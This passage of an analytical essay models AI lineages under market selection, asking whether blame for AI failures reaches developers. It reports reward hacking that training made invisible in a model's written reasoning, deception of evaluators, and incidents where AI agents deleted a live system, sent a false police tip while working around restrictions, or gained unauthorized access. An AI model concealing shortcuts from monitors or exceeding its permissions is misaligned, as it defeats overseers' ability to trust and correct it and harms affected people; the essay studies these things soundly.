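Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. That makes the first two terms a covariance, and the result is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

where T is the average level of the trait. The ratio ω does the job of relative fitness, w/w̄. The transmission term is zero for any trait that one can read off the text, because a flattering answer remains flattering no matter which version of the model wrote it. It need not be zero for a trait measured inside the model, since training can change how the model represents a concept.

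Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with hints that were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and trained another group without hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer changed with the hint. Using two hints let them distinguish following a hint from happening to make the same mistake.

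When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training, and the same was true of the group trained without hints. The model learned to follow hints only when they were right at least 50% of the time, probably because the questions had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Somewhere between 25% and 50%, agreeing with the user became a better strategy for this model than doing the sum.

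The model learned to follow hints even though the grader always assigned blame correctly. It scored nothing whenever it followed a wrong hint in training, but following hints still gained more reward overall than it lost. The damage appears when users offer wrong suggestions more often than the training data did, after the training that favoured the habit has ended. Likewise, in a market, a trait whose benefit exceeds its full penalty spreads even when every failure is attributed correctly.

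The estimated covariance closely matches the measured change in sycophancy, which shows that one can measure selection inside a real training run. The match doesn't show that one can predict selection, because the equation is true by definition once every quantity in it is known. The small remaining gap therefore mostly reflects the error from estimating probabilities on a limited sample.

Another experiment by Soubki and colleagues comes closer to predicting how training changes a model. They trained a larger model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program had identified. They chose five features that were more active with correct answers before training, five that were more active with wrong answers, and five with no clear relation to either. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active, the second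 less active, and the third stayed near its starting level. The initial correlation therefore indicated the direction of change for most features but not its size, because the features levelled off after three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving.

The same limit probably applies to measurements of how a harmful trait correlates with sales today. The correlation indicates where the market is heading now, but it can change as competitors, customers and the traits change.

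Traits can also become more common without increasing reward, if they tend to accompany something that does. In a simulation with 8,192 possible answers, Soubki and colleagues showed that a trait with no effect on reward became more common if it tended to occur in high-quality answers and less common if it tended to occur in poor ones. They call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to what happened to the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. This complicates the comparison of AI to domesticated animals, because breeders also get traits that accompany the ones they select for.

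### When the penalty falls on getting caught

Soubki and colleagues suggest measuring an unwanted trait and subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. In the hint experiment, a large enough penalty on following wrong hints should work, because the researchers know which hints are wrong. For most harmful traits, though, a grader sees only signs of the trait, and an answer can have the trait without showing them.

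Harris gives the simplest theoretical case. Each AI program in the model has two independent characteristics, its real capability and its strategy for deceiving its evaluators, and its total fitness is the sum of their contributions, f_C + f_D. Programs design their successors, and deceptive and honest programs are equally good at designing capable ones. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit, and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy, which can only reproduce itself exactly.

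Under these assumptions, average capability and average deception both rise to the highest levels that the population can reach. The characteristics vary independently, so some program can combine the best available capability with the best available deception. Locked copies preserve every success, so the best available level of each never falls. Harris had already shown that locking makes average total fitness converge to its maximum. Average deception must therefore reach its maximum too, because capability can't make up for a shortfall in deception.

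In this form, the result is close to an assumption, because deception adds to fitness and never subtracts from it. If f_D includes the penalty for being caught, the proof still works as long as total fitness never becomes negative. The population then converges on whichever strategy has the highest benefit after penalties, which could be honesty.

The running example, with invented numbers, shows how this undermines the break-even rule. Suppose half of all lineages are honest, a quarter deceive crudely and a quarter deceive carefully. Both kinds of deception bring a benefit of 0.02 and risk a penalty of 0.10. Investigators trace half of the crude lineages' failures but only a tenth of the careful ones'. The crude lineages then have a fitness of 0.97, the careful ones 1.01 and the honest ones 1. The careful lineages are fitter than the honest ones even though average attribution across the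 deceptive lineages is 0.3, above the break-even level of 0.2.

| Period | Honest | Crude deception | Careful deception | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 28 | 53% | 11% | 35% | 0.20 |
| 62 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 200 | 21% | 0% | 79% | 0.10 |

Deception declines for 28 periods, at first by a quarter of a point per period, as in the original example. Over that time, selection replaces crude deceivers with careful ones, which lowers average attribution until it reaches break-even. By period 62, deception is back at half the market and still growing. For deception to keep declining, attribution has to exceed break-even for the least detectable form of the trait, not just on average.

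Better tracing of crude deception alone would not help. If investigators caught 90% of it, crude lineages would disappear sooner, but careful ones would be as fit as before. Careful deception's advantage over crude deception is the difference in their returned shares multiplied by L, which is 0.04 when investigators trace half of the crude failures and 0.08 when they trace nine-tenths. Concealment would have to reduce a lineage's fitness by more than this advantage to be the worse choice. But careful deception gains only 0.01 over honesty in this example, so a reduction of just over 0.01 would be enough to remove it altogether.

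### Google's training run

Google has observed something like this in practice. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on its latest model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training had put pressure on the written reasoning. The run let Google see what happens to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

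According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half.

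The selection pressure was against hacking and mentioning it together. A model can avoid that combination by dropping either one, and mentioning a hack brings no reward, so the model had less to lose by dropping the mention. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. If hacks that happen to go unmentioned score slightly better, ordinary reinforcement makes them more common.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related words stayed about the same throughout that run, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that this pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway because hacking was rewarded. The figures also come from one small run and depend on how well Google could recognise a hack that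 the model never mentioned.

Grading only the final answer may not fully solve the problem. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which researchers penalized a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, which was not penalized.

Harris proposes measuring the success of AI programs with automatic, objective tests instead of human judgment. That might remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though Harris accepts that reward hacking would remain. The Google run suggests that what the penalty depends on matters more than whether a person or a program does the evaluating. If a penalty requires evidence that a model can leave out, training can favour leaving it out in either case.

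Training can therefore lower attribution before a model has any customers. A model's written reasoning is some of the best evidence an investigator could have after a failure. If training has taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning, its failures will be harder to trace than those of a competitor whose model still mentions them. The idea that honest models might be easier to blame was earlier only a plausible guess. This run shows one way it could happen, although nobody has yet shown that it affects who gets blamed in a real market.

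### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A single training run of a small model produced about 164,000 graded programs, from two passes through 10,239 problems with eight programs per problem each time. Each group of eight is a poor sample. If half of a model's answers are bad, the bad share in one group typically differs from the true share by 18 percentage points, and Rad and colleagues compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift. Over thousands of groups, most of this variation cancels out, which is how even a J of 0.3 could produce a visible improvement. A market with five or ten independent lineages and a few serious incidents per period has far fewer trials to average over, so chance variation could outweigh the effect of the same J.

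Training also has a single grader that applies the same rule to every answer and compares answers to the same question. Customers, journalists, courts and regulators each see different failures and react differently. They rarely compare two models on the same job, so a model that companies trust with difficult work may collect more blame than one that only drafts emails. The noise in Rad and colleagues' experiment was random for each program, but mistakes about a well-known product tend to repeat, so a model with a good reputation may escape suspicion for years.

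Training experiments also leave out financial liability. A developer blamed for a failure can hire lawyers, settle out of court, rewrite its terms of service or pass the cost on to customers. Misplaced blame can also bankrupt an innocent competitor, whereas a grader's errors in training only reduce accuracy somewhat. Developers, unlike graded answers, can anticipate a penalty and change their models to avoid it, which could make market discipline stronger than selection alone would suggest.

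The most important difference is in J. In the experiment, the researchers fixed the error rates, so a good program was equally likely to get an undeserved failing grade however many bad programs surrounded it. When error rates are fixed, the grader's quality decides the outcome, and the starting point affects only how long it takes. In a market, each harmless lineage receives more misdirected blame as harmful ones spread, so the starting point can also decide the outcome.

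## Who is blamed when deployed AI fails?

When a deployed system fails, customers, engineers, police officers and jurors decide whose fault it was, and some of them have a stake in the answer.

### Where jurors put the AI's share

An American court can't find an AI system at fault, because the system is not a legal person. Jurors who think the AI did wrong must shift that blame to a person or company, or drop it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in an experiment with 199 American participants acting as jurors.

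Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system, and the deployer (the company that offers the system to users). The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

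About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40% of answers about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in 16% or fewer of answers about the other two cases. The researchers had written the manuscript and deleted-data cases so that the deployer helped cause the harm. One participant gave the system that deleted the data 65% of the fault because it acted without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Another gave it 35% but reasoned that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed.

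Nguyen and colleagues measure in two ways how much of the AI's blame shifts to users and victims. In the manuscript case, one participant first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, they gave 12% to the victim, 47% to the deployer and 41% to the user.

*Absolute leakage* compares the second answer with one in which the deployer takes over the AI's whole share, leaving 10% for the victim, 55% for the deployer and 35% for the user. By this measure, 2 points leaked to the victim and 6 to the user, so the deployer avoided 8 of the AI's 15 points. *Proportional leakage* instead compares the second answer with one in which the three remaining shares grow by the same factor until they add up to 100%. Dividing each by 0.85 gives 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%, which match the participant's answer after rounding, so there was no proportional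 leakage.

Two other participants gave the same first answer but made different changes. The table shows all three, with this participant in the middle row. In the last two columns, a positive number means the deployer received less blame than it would under the comparison.

| Second answer (victim, deployer, user) | Absolute leakage (points) | Proportional leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | 0 | −8 |
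| 12%, 47%, 41% | 8 | 0 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | 25 | 17 |

Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 (27%), after the researchers excluded two answers that had given the AI all the blame. The gap comes from answers like the one in the middle row.

The proportional measure shows whether jurors turned against the user or victim once they could no longer blame the AI. It also resembles how American courts usually divide a bankrupt defendant's share. The absolute measure is based on the view that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, which Nguyen and colleagues describe without fully endorsing. The absolute measure is more relevant to selection, which depends on how much of the cost reaches the company, regardless of what jurors intended.

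Both percentages count answers in which some blame moved, so a juror who moved 8 points of blame counts as much as one who moved 25. They also leave out the three-quarters of answers that never blamed the AI. For these reasons, neither percentage estimates the returned share. Every participant also answered the two questions in the same order, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency between a first and a second answer.

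The experiment also treats the deployer and the company that trained the model as one party. Nguyen and colleagues expect real companies to divide the liability by contract. A deployer that pays in full may recover nothing from the developer, in which case the liability imposes no loss on the model's lineage.

The participants also knew that an AI system was involved and what it had done. Suppose the deployer did train the model and a court divided the loss like one of the three jurors in the table. The company would bear 55%, 47% or 30% of the loss, all above the break-even level of 20% in the running example. But if only one such loss in five led to a claim, and nothing else penalized the company, the returned share would be 11%, 9% or 6%, all below break-even. In this example, whether anyone sues matters more than which juror hears the case.

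### How autonomy shifts blame

Jurors in that experiment divided 100% of the blame among the parties. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) instead had participants rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. In their five experiments, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after someone had used it. One experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself.

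| What the AI decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The method: the user asked only for money | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifts when the AI chooses the method. Letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference, even though in that version it hacked the banks to gain power. Coding agents mostly belong in the middle row, since users set the goal and let the agent choose the commands. If real users react like these participants, they will probably blame themselves less as they delegate more, which would raise the returned share.

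People still blamed the AI less than they blamed a person. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack the banks, blame for the human averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same thing.

Another experiment added the AI's developer, which had either skipped safety tests or run them, learned that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway. Participants judged the developer an important cause of the loss. Their ratings of the user fell clearly when the AI had chosen the method and fell less when the user had ordered the hacking. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

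That is encouraging for attribution. It suggests that people blame users partly because they have no other human to blame. But Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong. A customer whose files have disappeared seldom knows which tests the developer skipped, and may not know who the developer is.

In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame averaged 79 for the tool, 70 for the model and 28 for the user. The user's average had been 50 when the AI was a single system. Different companies often make the model and the tool. If customers assign blame the same way, the company that built the tool may be blamed more than the developer whose model made the plan.

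### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even when that human had little control over it. She called such a person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who had struggled to understand what their automated systems were doing.

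Experiments give mixed support for this as a general rule. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, and one in which they blamed robots more than people for refusing to sacrifice a few lives to save many. They also cite a healthcare study that found little difference, and an agriculture study in which a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same decision. Results differ even among driving studies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people in one study blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made a mistake, while people in another blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

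These findings don't show that developers face consequences when people blame machines. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment, based on publicized AI failures, in which participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong when it had violated a moral rule, but did not judge the organization, programmers or users behind it more harshly. Blaming only the AI doesn't put its lineage at a disadvantage unless somebody also stops using the model. In another study they cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines and expected developers to pay more. A survey about who did wrong may therefore understate what people would make a company pay.

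### Disputed cases

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder summarizes the newspaper's investigation in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

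Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It called the interruption extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro asks for permission by default before it acts. But the Financial Times found that AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon later made this approval mandatory.

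Both accounts can be true. Amazon's explanation shows why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did, and a different tool with the same permissions might have made a small repair. The new approval rule is a sensible precaution against any tool's mistakes, but it does nothing to favour tools that make fewer. Neither account names the language model Kiro was using, so a reader who blamed the AI still wouldn't know which lineage to avoid.

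In another case, nobody noticed the failure at first. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7.

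The police answered that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. Two days later, Anthropic described the tip and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged their real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of them to persistence, a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

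The police had the false tip in their records but did not know that an AI had written it, and the developer took more than two months to find the tip in its logs. If a customer had been running the model without keeping logs, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder under the name of an imaginary witness. The planned changes to training may make the behaviour rarer, but they would do so through transmission rather than market selection.

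In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

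In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Its total of about $243 million was nearly twice the entire compensatory award, so a defendant's percentage of fault can be a poor guide to the size of its penalty.

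The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding data recorded just before the crash, which their own expert had recovered from the car. Tesla called this an honest mistake. A developer often controls the records that could prove its product was at fault, and few victims can afford an expert to find what is missing.

An older British case shows how long people can keep blaming the wrong party. From 1999, the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed shortfalls where no money was missing. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust and blamed the shortfalls on theft, fraud or carelessness by the people who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 of them. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the convictions.

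The Horizon case is a clear example of a leaked penalty, because for many years users lost savings and were sometimes imprisoned over the software's faults. But Horizon is not AI, and branch managers could not switch to a competing system, so no market was selecting among alternatives. Blaming users can also destroy the evidence that would correct the mistake. Each false shortfall that ended in a conviction entered the record as a crime, and a guilty plea seemed to confirm that the software had been right.

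### When the user really is at fault

Blaming the user is sometimes correct. The Tesla driver did take his eyes off the road, and the user who ordered an AI to hack bank accounts intended the theft. A disposition should count against its model lineage only when a model without it would have avoided the loss in the same situation.

Suppose careless instructions lead a harmless model to delete important files in 10 of every 1,000 jobs, and a harmful model to do so in 30. Ten of the harmful model's failures would have happened with either model, so blaming users for those ten does not weaken selection against the harmful model, but blaming them for all 30 removes it. Blaming the developers for every failure would preserve the difference of 20 between the two models, but users would then have less reason to write careful instructions.

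By this test, Amazon's account of the Kiro incident would be right if other coding tools with the same permissions would also have deleted the environment. Neither side offers this comparison, which would require running several tools on copies of the same system. Amazon could probably do that, but an outside customer could not.

A model can also be at fault when its user is guilty. A model that refuses a user's order to steal prevents the theft, so willingness to obey is itself a disposition on which lineages can differ. The participants who gave the obedient AI an average of 47 points of blame may have been thinking of this. If everybody blames only the user, models that refuse such orders gain no advantage over models that obey them.

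### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Software could do some of this work. Researchers test diagnostic tools on benchmarks such as Who&When, which contain logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents with roles such as planner, web searcher and programmer. A tool must identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

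*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A second agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and this became the final answer. Tracing the information to its source leads to the program, which had made no mistake. BLADE therefore estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on and checks whether the agent used that information faithfully. It then chooses the decisive step from the whole log.

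Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,228 failed runs from five collections. Two of the collections contain failures that occurred naturally, and the other three contain mistakes that researchers planted.

| Collection | Type of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
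| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

These averages were the best of the eight methods compared, but planted mistakes raise them. On the two collections of natural failures, BLADE found the right step only 42.5% of the time on average. Planted mistakes may be easier to find because they interrupt a run that was otherwise going well.

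Failures are harder to trace in longer logs. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested methods on 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps. The method that was best at finding the exact step did so 23.6% of the time and came within five steps only 36% of the time. It named the right role 52% of the time.

More capable models have not solved the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five recent commercial models to diagnose the Who&When failures. The models named the right agent 57% to 82% of the time but the right step only 25% to 52%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on agents, naming the right one in 82% of the hand-crafted runs, but it found the right step in only 36% of them. When one agent acts often, a model can easily name it correctly for the wrong reason.

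Failures are hard to attribute partly because evidence is missing. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures from the logs alone, because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. The researchers then built a set of 220 failures with complete records. With these records, automated diagnosis averaged 66% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 30% in identifying the faulty step, compared with 54% and 17% when the researchers hid the inputs and the system's settings. Letting the diagnosis tool rerun parts of the failed task raised accuracy on the step to 33%. Human experts also disagreed in some cases. Their first independent judgments scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement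 and 0 is chance.

Two-thirds accuracy might still be enough for selection if investigators examined every failure. In a market with three equally common lineages, one of them harmful, suppose a tool identifies the culprit 66.8% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Each harmless lineage would bear 16.6% of the penalty, and net attribution would be about 0.50, well above the running example's break-even level of 0.2. But if investigators examined fewer than about 40% of failures and the rest of the cost leaked, net attribution would fall below break-even.

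This calculation assumes that naming an agent identifies a lineage, but that isn't true in these tests. In BLADE, an agent is whichever participant the log records as acting, such as the planner in one run. Chen and colleagues say they assign blame to functional components, which may be parts of a single agent. The agents in a system often all run on the same model, so a tool could name the wrong agent and still identify the right lineage. If they run on different models, identifying the lineage requires a record of which model and version filled each role at the time.

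Even with that record, one mistake doesn't reveal a lasting disposition, because the agent may have had poor instructions or bad luck. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would have to run several models many times with the same role and instructions and compare how often each failed, as in the file-deletion example. None of these benchmarks does this, because their makers built them to help developers repair one system.

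That purpose also affects what counts as the right answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, assigned to check facts, misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. This helps an engineer decide which part to fix. But if the two agents run on different models, a penalty based on that attribution would fall on the model that checked badly and miss the one that invents facts.

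### Failures that never enter a database

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm involving AI, and Nguyen and colleagues cite them as documenting hundreds of cases. Counting how often the developer in such a case paid, apologized or lost customers would overestimate the returned share, possibly by a large factor, because a case enters the database only after somebody has recognized that AI was involved.

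Suppose a database contains 100 failures of equal cost, and the right developer bore the full cost of 60 of them. The returned share among these cases is 0.6, however many other failures the database omits because they were mistaken for user error or never noticed. If there were another 100 such failures of the same cost, the true share is 0.3. If there were 400, it is 0.12, which is below the break-even level in the running example.

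The missing failures probably also differ from the recorded ones. A conventional program often stops with an error message, but an AI agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains, and the effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later. A 13-hour outage attracts journalists, but a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet may cause a loss a year later, when nobody remembers which tool produced it. A database built from news reports would therefore contain more evidence about dispositions that cause sudden, visible damage than about those that cause small errors in many places.

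Better access to logs reduces the problem but does not remove it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of roughly 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models might have reached the internet. The company found three in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, it discovered that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January.

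Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. That is fairly good evidence that it had not overlooked many more of that kind. However, the search started from signs of internet access, and a flattering answer or an invented fact leaves no comparable sign. Few customers could search on this scale, and any that did would see only their own records.

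Estimating the returned share would require starting from losses instead of known AI incidents. An insurer or regulator could draw a random sample of business losses, including those that companies attributed to staff mistakes, and investigate whether an AI system contributed to each. It would then need to determine which model was involved, whether other models would have made the same mistake, and how much of the cost reached the developer. Such a study would be expensive, and it would still miss losses that nobody noticed.

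## What happens to a model after its developer is blamed?

Once people correctly blame a developer, the harmful disposition can become rarer in two ways. Customers may leave or regulators may restrict the product, so the lineage loses deployments to its competitors, which is a fitness penalty. Or the developer may keep its customers and remove the fault from the next version. This correction doesn't require a fitness penalty, but the developer must know what went wrong and have a reason to fix it.

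### Losing deployments and fixing the fault

In the Price equation, lost deployments belong to the selection term and corrections to the transmission term, which the earlier calculations set to zero. To bring it back, let c be the fraction of harmful deployments from which developers remove the trait in one period. Selection alone would leave a harmful share of p·w₁/w̄, and correction takes away a fraction c of that. The total change is then

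Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)/w̄ − c·p·w₁/w̄

The next table applies this to the running example. The correction rates, like the other numbers, are invented, and any cost that doesn't return to the harmful lineages counts as leaked. Changes are rounded and given in percentage points over one period.

| Returned share a | Corrected per period | Change from selection | Change from correction | Total change |
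|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0% | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0 | 1% | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 5% | +0.50 | −2.52 | −2.03 |
| 0.3 | 5% | −0.25 | −2.49 | −2.74 |

In the fourth row, harmful lineages are not penalised for their failures and selection favours them, yet the trait declines about eight times as fast as in the first row. A correction rate of 1% per period has much less effect, and with no penalty the trait settles at 49% of the market. Developers would have to correct about 2% per period to eliminate it, because a rare trait competes almost entirely with harmless lineages and so has a larger advantage over the average.

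Cancelled contracts are an incomplete measure of market discipline because developers can correct a model before customers leave. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. Users complained in public, and within days the company withdrew the update and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI clearly didn't wait for its customers to leave before it acted. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August, though it might have grown faster without the episode.

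### Uber's crash in Arizona

Two accidents with self-driving cars left unusually good public records of what happened afterwards. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

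Only the driver faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, KQED (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. The NTSB's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, also gives her inattention as the probable cause, but it lists Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

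Uber also faced consequences, although this looks like a textbook moral crumple zone. It stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state. In May it closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 drivers for 40 cars. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, having previously tested there at up to 45. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, and it later sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion.

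Uber also changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might cross the road, and so that it kept track of an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. The new version no longer held back the brakes in an emergency, and Uber left Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on as a second safeguard. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is decent evidence that Uber had fixed this fault, but weaker evidence about safety in general, because Uber ran the test itself and used the crash that had prompted the changes.

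The simulated software existed well before prosecutors charged the driver. Charging her did not stop Uber from learning what had failed, because Uber had the car's recordings and NTSB investigators told it about the safety problems they found.

### Cruise's suspension in California

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

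Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, on the grounds that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*.

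In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand the business.

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One death | One injury |
| Human in the car | Distracted safety driver | None |
| Stage | Testing without passengers | Commercial service |
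| Dealings with officials | Discussed safety failings with the NTSB | Left the dragging out of its account to the DMV |
| State suspends operations | After 8 days | After 22 days |
| Correction | New software, second operator, closer monitoring | Software recall |
| Eventual outcome | Uber sold the unit | General Motors ended robotaxi funding |

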